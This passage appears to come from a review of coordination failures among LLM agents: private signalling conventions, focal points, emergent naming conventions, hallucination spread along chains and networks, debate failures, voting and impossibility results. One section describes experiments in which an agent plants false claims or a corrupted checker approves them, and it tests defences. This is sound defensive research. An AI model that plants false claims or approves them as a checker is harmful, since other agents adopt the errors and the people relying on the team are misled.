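Knowing that the partner is a copy is a good reason to signal only if the model would choose the same convention every time. GPT-5.2 behaved as if it had a consistent convention when it didn't. The earlier evidence of variation within one model suggests why assuming a shared convention is risky even between copies.

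These games don't show which step of the reasoning fails. An agent may overlook that no convention exists, or it may notice this and still misjudge how its partner will read the light. Gemini's reasoning points to the second problem, at least in that game.

### More reasoning and newer models

More reasoning made some smaller models worse. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 points with low reasoning effort, 0.97 with medium and 0.86 with high. Hayler and colleagues found that the model more often hallucinated a shared convention with more effort, and assumed its partner would follow it. They report the same tendency for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores (1.20, −0.75 and 0.41) are too noisy to show a trend.

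Among newer models, more effort helped, though by very different amounts:

| How often Alice removed the wall | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is generally much more capable than GPT-5.2, but it removed the wall far less often, so developers can't assume that upgrading the model will fix this problem.

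### When one answer stands out

Cat and Dog is a hard case because neither convention stands out. Often one option does stand out, and people use it to coordinate without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points. For example, if pairs of strangers are offered a prize for naming the same number from 1 to 100, many people will say 1, 50 or 100.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions of this kind that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. It measured the chance that two randomly chosen players would pick the same answer. The main comparison used open models such as Llama 3 and GPT-oss. When asked to coordinate, these models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. They tended to choose central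 options where people relied on cultural cues. When asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models did as well as people or better.

More reasoning didn't clearly help here either. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option on its list. The researchers had shuffled the lists, so its partner might have seen a different option first.

The wording of a task can also supply a focal point. In one of Hayler and colleagues' card games, a player could signal card 1 or 2 by playing A or C. Both ways of matching letters to cards scored equally well, but most models matched A with 1 and C with 2, and different models playing together averaged 9.53 out of 10. The models played as "code agents", which write a complete program for both roles before play begins.

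Wording can also create a second focal point that competes with the first. In another game, one lever paid slightly more than the others, and a different lever had a big red arrow on it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-paying one. Both choices are easy to defend, but agents that choose differently fail to coordinate.

Alphabetical order caused similar trouble in Cat and Dog. Some programs paired "cat" with "on", while others read off and on as 0 and 1, which paired "cat" with "off". The order also varies by language, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. The code agents averaged 9.75 points when one program played both roles, but −0.51 when programs from different models played together.

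### A shared text of coordination principles

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text of general principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, and put it in every agent's prompt. In the version they wrote by hand, the agent must avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. The agent checks whether a different, equivalent signalling convention would have worked just as well, and whether two players in the same position could swap roles.

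In Cat and Dog, the answer to the first question is yes, so the agent should remove the wall, and agents with the text in their prompts did so. Across all 16 pairings of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, the average score was 3.3 points without help and 4.3 with worked examples from other games. With the text, every pairing scored 5. The effect of the text is clear, but the benefit of the examples is uncertain because each pairing played only five games per condition.

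Results in other games were mixed. The table gives average scores in self-play, with the share of games that failed badly in brackets.

| | Grok 4.1 Fast without the text | With it | GPT-5.2 without the text | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.75 (53%) | 5.00 (0%) | 4.50 (9%) | 5.00 (0%) |
| Ten rounds of signalling | 95.8 (4%) | 50.0 (0%) | 82.7 (16%) | 50.0 (0%) |
| Card game with one best scheme | 7.38 (23%) | 8.22 (5%) | 8.92 (10%) | 7.64 (18%) |
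| Fragile bridge | −149.7 (14%) | −15.9 (30%) | −13.0 (10%) | −13.7 (10%) |

The text reduced the failure rate in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. Its main drawback appeared in the ten-round game, which is like Cat and Dog played ten times in a row, so the players can learn each other's convention and earn up to 100 points. With the text, they gave up points for certainty in every round instead of establishing an arbitrary convention, and earned 50.

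The bridge collapses if both players stay on it for too long, so one has to go first. Either player could, and the team needs to choose one arbitrarily. Agents with the text sometimes waited for each other instead, until the game was lost.

Hayler and colleagues also had an LLM propose and revise such texts, and kept those that raised cross-play scores in two games. The winning text tells agents to prefer actions that are reasonable under several interpretations a partner might plausibly have. It was about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten one and worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast. Under this rule, the storage agent would write "backup of this table finished at 02:10" instead of "clean".

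Neither text improved scores in a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game that depends on hints. The handwritten text also did little for code agents in games other than Cat and Dog and the lever game. Most of the tests with text-based agents paired copies of one model, so there is much less evidence about how well the texts help different models work together. The texts are also instructions in ordinary language, so two agents could interpret them differently. Their principles are for situations where no one has fixed the meaning of particular signals in advance, as a message standard would.

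### Success without shared meaning

A private convention in Cat and Dog produces bad scores that a developer can see. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) instead studies mismatches that produce perfect scores. Its agents were simple learning programs, not LLMs. Each agent tracked the total reward from each use of a signal and favoured the uses with the highest totals.

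In each round, a sender sees a red or green state and sends a signal. A receiver, which can't see the state, then opens or closes a switch. Each colour has one right action, but the agents don't know which. The sender never sees what the receiver does. Both see the reward, and agents take both roles over time.

Suppose that "open" is right for red and "close" is right for green. Two agents could settle on these uses of a signal X, with a second signal, Y, used the opposite way:

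| | Sends X when it sees | On receiving X |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Red | Closes the switch |
| Agent 2 | Green | Opens the switch |

When Agent 1 sees red, it sends X and Agent 2 correctly opens the switch. When Agent 2 sees green, it sends X and Agent 1 correctly closes the switch. Each agent would do the wrong thing if it received its own message, so self-play would fail every time even though cross-play is perfect. This is the reverse of the pattern in Cat and Dog.

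Kondylidis and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times. In each run, the agents had 10,000 rounds to learn before the researchers changed who could interact and ran another 10,000. The researchers counted meanings as matching in a round if the sender, given the same signal, would have acted as the receiver did.

| First phase | Reward | Meanings matched | Change | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
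| Two agents | 100% | 49% | A third agent joins | 80% |
| Three agents, all interacting | 99% | 98% | A fourth agent joins | 99% |
| Three agents, two of them kept apart | 99% | 50% | Those two begin to interact | 71% |

The 49% is an average of two extremes. In about 40% of the pairs the meanings matched almost every time, and in another 40% they almost never did. The two groups earned similar rewards until a new partner arrived. Pairs with matching meanings then adapted to the newcomer, while coordination in the others fell towards chance.

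A short argument shows why three agents make a difference. Let s₁ be the colour for which Agent 1 sends X, and r₁ the colour that suits its action when it receives X. Two agents coordinate if s₁ = r₂ and s₂ = r₁, and nothing in these conditions forces s₁ to equal r₁. With three agents that all interact,

s₁ = r₂ = s₃ = r₁

Agent 2 has to respond correctly to both of the others, so Agents 1 and 3 must send X for the same colour. Agent 1 also has to respond correctly to Agent 3, so it must interpret X as the colour it sends X for. If Agents 1 and 3 never interact, this second requirement disappears, and Agent 1 can send X for one colour but interpret it as another. Adding agents doesn't prevent this by itself. Four agents in two groups had the same problem when they interacted only between groups.

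Unlike these programs, LLM agents can ask what a signal means and keep track of how each partner uses it. So although the experiment shows that success doesn't prove shared meaning, it doesn't show how often LLM agents succeed by misunderstanding each other.

For example, a storage agent might mark a table "ready" once it has backed it up, while a database agent takes "ready" to mean that no one is using the table, and empties it. This works for months because backups run only on tables that no one is using. Then a third agent joins, which also uses "ready" to mean that no one is using the table, and marks a table before its backup has run. The database agent empties the table and deletes the only copy of the data, even though it understood the message as the sender meant it.

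### Conventions that grow from repeated contact

Agents that meet repeatedly can develop a shared convention without anyone designing it. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) showed this with a naming game. In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs. Each agent chose one of ten letters, and both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. An agent saw only its own last five encounters, and its prompt didn't mention a larger group.

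With three of the four models, the whole population had settled on one letter by about round 15. Llama 2 took longer. The process depends on agents keeping their letter after a match and switching after a mismatch. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between two letters did this 99.4% and 97.3% of the time, respectively. Letters that were slightly more common therefore matched more often and spread. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

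Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may already have known what to do. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, most of which recognised a coordination game and said that the best move after a match was to repeat it. Flint Ashery and colleagues answered in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the models had described a game with a single partner. If every agent had always kept the first letter that worked, different pairs would have got stuck on different letters and the group would never have agreed.

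The dispute matters less for coordination than for claims about artificial societies, because the agents ended up with a shared signal either way. If knowledge from training does help, that is mildly encouraging for separately built agents, since most of the models tested had that knowledge.

The populations favoured some letters over others, and the favourites differed between models. Individual agents could start with no measurable preference and develop one from their past encounters. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), a follow-up study, simulated larger populations using choice probabilities taken from real models. Above a certain size, all populations that reached agreement under the same conditions settled on the same word. Two companies running large populations of different models could therefore each have a stable convention, and the two conventions could conflict when the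 populations met.

In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested which label a mixed population of models would adopt. They divided 24 agents equally among three models, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and filled the memories of each model's agents with a different meaningless label. In each encounter, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory. The prompts offered no reward for agreeing. In all seven model families, the population most often settled on the strongest model's label. With two models, the stronger one's label won between 67% and 83% of the time. When three models of similar size came from different families, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, with no clear leader.

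Minegishi and colleagues explain this with a "strength" w for each model, which measures how far it exaggerates the majority in its memory. If x_k is the share of label k in what the population says, and w_k is the strength of the model that introduced it, the share changes over time τ as

dx_k/dτ = x_k (w_k x_k − Σ_l w_l x_l²)

A label's share grows when its strength times its current share, w_k x_k, is above the weighted average over all labels. For three Gemma 4 models, from largest to smallest, the estimated strengths were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. If each label starts with a share of one third, the products are 1.15, 1.06 and 0.84, and their average is 1.02, so the largest model's label grows fastest and the smallest model's shrinks immediately. In the experiments, the largest model's label won 78% of the time.

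Mixed groups can also agree on names they invent. In *KoAGE* (2026), a study of new Korean words, communities of four different models coined shared names about as well as communities made up only of their strongest model. But the test was lenient, because it counted a name as shared once two agents reported it.

When agents learn by trial and error, a mismatch in the naming game loses 50 points, but in the staging task the company could lose its data at the first mismatch. Agents need a low-risk way to learn what a signal means before they act on it. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a program that does this for a harder version of Hayler and colleagues' ten-round game, in which a hidden rule scrambles Alice's signals. Bob declines to guess in the first round and earns 0.5 points. He then sees the right answer, works out what the signal meant, and earns 10 points in each of the other nine rounds, for a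 total of 90.5.

Grok 4.1 Fast also wrote a program that learns before it acts. Its Alice spends the first two rounds sending test signals in a fixed order, regardless of the right answer. Gemini's Bob would mistake the first test signal for a real one and could learn the wrong meaning. Each program works well when paired with itself, but the two are incompatible because the agents also need to agree on how to learn what signals mean.

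## Do errors grow or fade as agents pass them on?

The database agent may repeat a false "backup finished" message to a third agent that summarises the night's work, and a fourth may plan the next day from that summary. Each of them could pass the error on, correct it or build on it. In experiments, hallucination scores fell as answers moved along a chain of agents. Hallucination rose from round to round in networks where a researcher had planted false claims, but it did not grow when nobody planted anything, so the two results are mostly consistent.

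### Chains of agents

In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues ran 500 chains of agents on ten general-knowledge topics, such as photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and black holes. Half the chains had two agents and half had three. The first agent answered a prompt. Each later agent read the prompt and all earlier answers, then wrote its own.

| | First agent | Last agent |
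|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score, two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 |
| Hallucination score, three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 |
| Accuracy, two agents | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| Accuracy, three agents | 0.789 | 0.769 |

A lower hallucination score is better, so the answers improved on one measure but got slightly worse on the other. To see why, Jamshidi and colleagues split each answer into individual claims and matched each one to the closest claim in the next answer. In 35% of cases the next agent corrected a claim, and in 19% it brought one closer to the facts. It left a hallucination unchanged in 21% of cases and made one worse in 7%. In another 15%, it deleted a claim or damaged a true one.

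The deletions matter for teamwork. A summary that omits both the false backup report and the true note about Friday's customer demonstration contains fewer errors than the original, but it also gives the next agent less information.

### What the hallucination score measures

The score is not the share of claims that are false. If it were, 42% of the first agent's claims would be hallucinations, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 79%.

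The paper's basic formula compares each claim with a list of reference facts. It turns the claim's similarity to each fact into a set of probabilities, P, and compares P with a second set, Q, which puts all the probability on the closest fact. If M is the average of the two, the score is

h = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

A claim that resembles none of the facts closely enough scores 1. Even a perfectly supported claim can score about 0.40. This happens when its similarity is 1 to one fact and 0 to nine others, because the formula then gives the right fact a probability of only e/(e + 9) = 0.23 and splits the rest among the other nine.

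The reported figures don't come from this formula alone, and the final score of 0.272 is well below 0.40. They are a weighted average of an LLM judge's score and a rule-based score,

r = [(1 − s) + λψ] / (1 + λ)

where s is the similarity to the closest fact, ψ measures resemblance to known patterns of hallucination, and λ sets how much that resemblance counts. But ψ equals 0.5 even for a claim that has nothing in common with any pattern. With λ = 1, a perfectly supported claim would score 0.25 on this part. A perfect answer therefore needn't score zero, and the 36% drop in the score over three agents doesn't mean that 36% of the hallucinations disappeared. The direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

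There is a further complication. In the main experiment, the averages for each model match the averages for each position exactly, so GPT-5.3 must always have gone first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. The drop could simply mean that Llama writes answers that score lower. A separate test with three-agent chains in all six orders helps to separate the two explanations:

| Who wrote the final answer | Hallucination score | Accuracy |
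|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, after two others | 0.263 to 0.271 | 0.769 to 0.772 |
| DeepSeek-V3, after two others | 0.286 to 0.304 | 0.776 to 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3, after two others | 0.326 to 0.338 | 0.789 to 0.791 |
| A single agent (apparently GPT-5.3) | 0.417 | 0.792 |

When GPT-5.3 wrote last, its score was still clearly better than the single agent's. Just over half of the improvement remains when the model is the same, so revision does seem to help. The loss of accuracy almost disappears, which suggests that it came mostly from having Llama write last. But no order made the chain more accurate than a single agent. A single agent that could retrieve documents did better than any chain, with an accuracy of 0.798 or 0.815 (two tables in the paper differ). The topic mattered far more than either, with average accuracy ranging from 0.589 on black holes to 0.906 on photosynthesis.

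Models in these chains could also check what they read against what they had learned in training, an advantage that many teams lack. A model can check a false statement about photosynthesis this way, but the database agent learned nothing in training about whether last night's backup finished. Jamshidi and colleagues describe experiments with longer chains and with planted errors but report no results for either, so their evidence doesn't cover a false report about something that only the sender could see.

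### Networks with planted errors

The companion paper, *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), did plant errors. Six agents, two each on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. In each round, an agent read its neighbours' previous answers before writing its own. The hallucination rate is the share of an agent's claims that are unsupported and incorrect, so it is easier to interpret than the score used for chains. The amplification factor is the rate in the last round divided by the rate in the first, so a factor above 1 means the rate grew.

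| | Rate in round 1 | Rate in round 5 | Ratio | Reported factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.0 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Two agents plant matching false claims | 7.1% | 11.2% | 1.6 | 1.12 |
| One agent plants false claims | 8.2% | 14.6% | 1.8 | 1.28 |
| The checker approves false claims | 8.9% | 16.4% | 1.8 | 1.45 |

The reported factors are smaller than the ratios of the round-by-round rates, though they should be equal by the paper's definition. The conditions rank in the same order in both sets of figures, and neither set shows growth without interference.

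With interference, the growth factor rose as planted false claims made up more of the total, from 1.03 at 5% to 1.96 at 30%. It also rose with team size (from 1.18 for three agents to 1.61 for twelve) and with the number of rounds. Some of the measured hallucination may be the planted claims themselves, because the rate averages over all agents, including any that an attacker controls. In the runs with 10% planted claims, for example, the final rate was 10.6%.

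The factor also varied with how the agents were connected. It was 1.18 in a ring, where agents hear only from their immediate neighbors, 1.37 when every agent heard from every other, and 1.45 in a "scale-free" network, where a few hubs have most of the connections.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) offers a simple model of why connections matter. Let s(t) list how likely each agent is to hold a given error at step t, and let A be a matrix that records who reads whom. If β is the rate at which agents adopt the error from those they read, and δ the rate at which they drop it, then while few agents hold it,

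s(t + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)

where I is the identity matrix. The error grows if βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of A and measures how strongly messages feed back into the group. For a ring in which each agent reads both neighbours, ρ(A) is 2. For six agents that all read each other, it is 5. Suppose β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3. In the ring βρ(A) is 0.2, so the error fades, while in the fully connected team it is 0.5, so the same error spreads.

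For a one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero. An error can travel down the chain, but it never returns to an earlier agent as apparent confirmation, so it can't keep growing. This is a plausible reason for the difference between the two experiments, as are the planted errors. In the model, the fully connected team is the most vulnerable, but Jamshidi measured slightly more growth in the network with hubs, possibly because an agent that many others read spreads a mistake efficiently.

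The corrupted checker did the most damage. When ordinary agents planted false claims, the others adopted fewer of them in the second round than in the first (adoption fell from 18.3% to 15.0% with one such agent). When the checker approved false claims, adoption rose from 16.7% to 18.1%. Of the single defences, an honest external check reduced the hallucination rate most, from 11.8% to 8.9% in the tests with interference. Giving less weight to agents with poor records reduced it to 9.7%, and temporarily excluding them reduced it to 10.4%. All three measures together reduced it to 7.2%.

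### How much team structure amplifies errors

A much larger amplification figure comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They report that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. It would be natural to conclude that independent agents fail 17 times as often as one agent, but the success rates rule that out:

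| | Reported amplification | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| A coordinator with workers | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| A coordinator with workers that also talk to each other | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The last column divides each team's failure rate by the single agent's 53.4%. Kim and colleagues report a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than their average success rates imply. Even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1/0.534 = 1.87. The 17.2 is a "trace-level" estimate, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause.

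*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a general limit. Suppose n agents each handle one part of a job, each makes an error with probability p, and a single uncaught error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the job fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

so the team fails at most n times as often as one agent. With three agents and p = 5%, the job fails 14.3% of the time, or 2.9 times as often. A factor of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents, and the main comparison used teams of no more than four.

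The independent teams performed worst, but they are an unusually weak kind of team. Software joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so nothing could catch an error. Once the statistical analysis accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification factor by itself did not predict performance (p = 0.66).

The type of task affected results much more than team structure did on average. On financial research, a coordinator with workers raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could study company filings, news and operations separately. On a planning game where each move depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Independent agents completed 17.0% of those tasks, compared with 56.8% for one agent. All the arrangements had the same total reasoning budget, so teams had to use part of theirs for messages.

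Adding channels increased coordination failures, which include misread messages and clashes over who does what. The rate was 1.8% in teams with a coordinator, 3.2% in teams of equals, and 12.4% when workers had both a coordinator and direct contact with each other.

### What happens in discussions

Agents can talk each other out of correct answers, even though discussion gives an agent that is right the chance to explain why. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that debate could lower accuracy over time, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Agents often changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after reading their peers' reasoning, and tended to agree with flawed arguments instead of challenging them.

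Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns on a larger scale in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They ran 7,300 tasks, including medical questions, financial calculations and programming. In most debates, agents first answered alone, then read each other's answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could revise for up to four more rounds. If they still disagreed after the last round, a moderator or supervisor chose the answer. The agents ran on seven open-weight models, five of which had 20 billion parameters or fewer, so stronger models may resist peer pressure better.

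Pitre and colleagues mainly analysed 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. For comparison, they examined 500 that ended with a right answer, and found that 91.2% of those also contained at least one error.

| Share of debates containing the error | Right final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning or misunderstanding of the task | 35% | 35% |
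| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Failure to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |

Persistent wrong framing means the agents stick to a mistaken approach after someone offers a correction or an alternative. Premature consensus means they agree before checking the evidence. Ordinary mistakes were equally common in successful and failed debates, so Pitre and colleagues conclude that the main difference is whether the agents recover.

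That conclusion is partly true by definition, because a group usually has to abandon a wrong framing and correct its mistakes to reach the right answer. Premature consensus is more informative, because agents can agree too early on something true.

Even there, the gap between 20% and 71% probably exaggerates the difference. An LLM labelled the failed debates with a prompt that presupposed failure, but labelled the successful ones without being told how they had ended. In another experiment, Pitre and colleagues had an LLM label 304 debates without being told the outcomes. The debates came in matched pairs, one right and one wrong on the same question. The LLM labelled 134 of them as having premature consensus, split almost evenly between right and wrong. This experiment defined premature consensus a little more strictly, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But the matched pairs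 suggest that early agreement is common in both right and wrong debates, and may not do much to distinguish them.

The labels also give a rough measure of how common hallucination and semantic inconsistency were in failed debates. Weak, invented or unsupported evidence appeared in 567 of the 3,211 failed debates (18%), and unsupported assumptions or guesses appeared in 764 (24%). Agents interpreted the task or its terms differently in only 98 (3%). A low figure is to be expected here, because every agent received the same question and most questions had one right answer. Agents could interpret an instruction such as "clean up the staging data" in many more ways.

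### The second round

The number of errors peaked in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers. In that round, individual reasoning errors became less common and errors in reaching agreement became more common. Agents also grew more confident as they talked, whether or not they were right. Between the first round and the last, stated confidence rose by 10.5 points to 89% in debates that ended with a wrong answer, and by 5.5 points to 93% in those that ended with a right one. These final levels are so close that a teammate could learn little from them about whether an answer was right.

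None of this means that discussion made the answers worse overall. Pitre and colleagues recorded whether the majority was right at the start and whether the final answer was right. From their figures, one can work out how often each was correct:

| Task | Initial majority right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Financial calculations (FinQA) | 37% | 48% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 41% | 61% |
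| Harder questions of that kind (MuSiQue) | 21% | 36% |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 54% | 66% |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 7% | 63% |
| Ethical judgments | 71% | 62% |

The final answer was more often right on five of the six tasks. The gains may look larger than they are, especially in medicine, if a first round with many blank or "unknown" answers counted as a wrong majority. Still, many groups that started badly recovered. The exception was ethical judgments, where a correct majority changed to a wrong answer in 12% of debates and a wrong majority recovered in only 3%.

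Correct minorities usually lost. Across all tasks, an agent that was right at the start helped to overturn a wrong majority in 5.8% of debates, and the group overruled such an agent in 13.5%. Larger teams were worse in this respect:

| Team size | Correct minority prevails | Group overrules correct minority |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 7.9% | 11.4% |
| Five agents | 4.1% | 14.7% |
| Seven agents | 2.5% | 17.7% |

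We would expect some of the increase in the last column, because a larger team is more likely to contain at least one agent with the right answer. That can't explain why minorities prevailed less often. The reason may be that an agent in the minority can have five opponents to persuade instead of one.

Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became less common, but the larger teams more often failed to recover after an agent had abstained. Retrieval made a far bigger difference, because it gave the agents information that none of them had rather than more opinions about the same information. On the two sets of questions that require combining several facts, it cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%.

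Premature consensus may be predictable. Pitre and colleagues trained a small model to predict it one round ahead, using only changes in agents' answers and stated confidence. The model classified 66% of debates correctly, compared with 56% for a baseline that never gives a warning. This is a modest gain, and they didn't test whether acting on the warnings would improve the answers.

### When voting helps

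A vote is a simpler way to combine answers than a discussion. Suppose three agents each have a probability p of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.8 this is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, so a vote raises accuracy from 80% to nearly 90%. The gain comes from questions on which one agent is wrong and the other two outvote it. If the agents tend to be wrong on the same questions, this happens less often and the gain is smaller.

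| How the errors fall | One agent | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with an 80% chance of being right on every question | 80% | 89.6% |
| Clustered, with a 95% chance on three quarters of the questions and 35% on the rest | 80% | 81.5% |
| Identically, so that all three are right or wrong together | 80% | 80% |

In the clustered case, voting lowers accuracy on the hard questions. Each agent is right only 35% of the time, so two wrong agents often outvote one that is right, and accuracy falls to 28%. The improvement on easy questions barely makes up for this loss. Real models can behave similarly. In Mehta's experiment with repeated runs, a vote of three barely improved GPT-5's accuracy.

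Mixing models to make agents' errors less alike doesn't always improve accuracy. In Jamshidi's network experiments, teams of six copies were right 77.1% of the time with GPT-5.3, 82.4% with Qwen3.8-Max and 84.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A team with two of each was right 81.2% of the time, almost exactly the average of the three. The agents had read each other's answers for several rounds, which may have removed much of the benefit of starting with different answers.

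The same arithmetic shows how quickly that can happen. Take three agents that would each be right 80% of the time alone, and let the second and third read the first one's answer before voting. Suppose that each of them copies it half the time and otherwise answers independently. A single copy is enough to give the first agent's answer two votes out of three, and there is at least one copy 75% of the time. The majority is then right with probability

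0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.896 = 0.824

Voting loses most of its benefit, even though the agents copy only half the time. If they voted before reading each other's answers, they would keep that benefit but lose any evidence they might have shared.

In the staging task, agents may have no independent evidence to vote on. If three of them have read the storage agent's "backup finished" message, they may well vote three to none that the backup exists. Their agreement rests on that one report, which is based on no observation if the storage agent never checked. Having one agent open the backup log would settle the matter better than adding any number of voters.

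## Can a team fail when every agent is right?

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) describes two ways a team can fail without any agent reasoning badly. The team may lack the one fact it needs to decide what to do, for example because no agent has opened the backup log. Or any two agents' views may be consistent even though the whole team's views are not. A better model won't necessarily help with either problem, so a company needs to know whether a failure calls for a better model, more information, or a change in who controls the shared data.

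### Situations that look alike

Suppose the database agent must decide whether to empty a table. Its only evidence is the message "backup finished", which the storage agent sends whether or not the backup worked. The team can't tell whether a backup exists, even though the right action depends on it.

Heng puts this in general terms. Let x be a possible state of the world, Ω(x) everything the team observes in that state, and C(x) the set of actions that would be valid in it. A policy chooses an action from the observation alone. Some policy is valid in every state if and only if, for every observation y,

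⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, taken over all states x with Ω(x) = y

The team can guarantee a valid action exactly when at least one action is valid in every state that fits what the team has seen.

The proof relies on the fact that a policy's action depends only on its observation, so the policy picks the same action in every state x that produces the observation y. If the policy is always valid, that action belongs to C(x) for each of those states, so the sets all have an action in common. Conversely, if the sets have an action in common for every y, a policy that picks such an action for each y is always valid.

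If the company insists on an empty table whenever a backup exists, the only valid action is "empty" in the world with a backup and "leave it alone" in the world without one. Every policy is therefore wrong in at least one of the two worlds. Discussion doesn't help, because each message depends only on what the agents have already seen and read, so the conversation would be the same in both worlds. Perfect sharing can give a team the view of a single planner, but that planner couldn't tell the two worlds apart either.

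Choosing at random helps only a little. Suppose k states look alike and no action is valid in more than one of them. A random policy uses the same probabilities in all k states. If p_i is its chance of acting validly in state i, then

p_1 + p_2 + … + p_k ≤ 1

because no action counts towards two of these chances. At least one p_i is therefore 1/k or less. With two such states the team can guarantee no better than 50%, and with ten no better than 10%. Partial overlap makes a difference. If three states allow the actions {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, no single action is valid in all three, but an agent that picks a, b or c at random is right two times in three.

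These guarantees cover the worst state, so they don't predict how often a team will fail. If backups succeed on 99 nights out of 100, a database agent that always empties the table is right on 99% of nights but always wrong when the backup fails. Heng traces the idea to older work on reinforcement learning and distributed computing.

### Hiding the deciding event

To test the theorem, Heng gave the model GPT-6-sol 40 tasks. Each contained a log of 60 events in which three teams committed, reverted or reapplied changes to a shared setting, and the model had to name the version now in force. Heng then hid the last event. It could have been any of three operations, each leaving a different version in force, so a guess would be right about 13 times in 40.

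| Correct answers out of 40 | Last event visible | Last event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium and high reasoning effort | 40, 40, 40 | 12, 17, 14 |
| A planner and a verifier | 40 | 13 |
| Majority vote of five answers | 40 | 13 (of 39) |
| A search tool that can't reveal the event | 40 | 13 |
| A search tool that can reveal the event | 40 | 40 |
| One sentence naming the current version | 40 | 40 |

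None of the low scores is significantly better than chance. The prompt was the same whichever event had occurred, so no solver could have done reliably better, and these scores are little evidence about the model. The two perfect scores in the last column show that the model could do the task when it had a tool that could fetch the one fact it lacked.

The test also required an answer. If "ask which event came last" had counted as valid, it would have been valid in all three states, so the sets would have overlapped and the impossibility would have disappeared. Heng accepts that an agent can avoid the impossibility by stopping, escalating or asking for confirmation, but it then sacrifices progress. The database agent, for example, always has a valid move if it may leave the table alone until someone has opened the log. The theorem therefore applies to forced choices, and many choices in teamwork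 aren't forced, although a deadline can force them.

An agent hallucinates when it could ask but instead states an unsupported answer as fact. GPT-6-sol is not a clear case of this because it had to answer, and its stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45, not far above the true odds.

Heng repeated the test on 80 new tasks with two Claude models, which also got everything right when given the missing fact. Without it, Opus 5.5 scored 13 to 21 and Haiku 5.5 scored 0 to 6, both below the roughly 27 expected from guessing among the three possible versions. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku assumed that the hidden event had changed nothing, which was always wrong. Training a model to abstain could lead it to ask instead of making such assumptions, but someone would still have to supply the answer.

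### Views that agree only in pairs

Agents can also have all the relevant facts between them and fail to fit them together. In Heng's example, three agents record the length of the same beam. The design agent converts 1 m to 1000 mm. The fabrication agent converts this to inches but divides by 25 instead of 25.4, which gives 40 inches instead of 39.37. The cost agent converts the inches back to metres correctly, multiplying by 0.0254:

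1 × 1000 ÷ 25 × 0.0254 = 1.016 m

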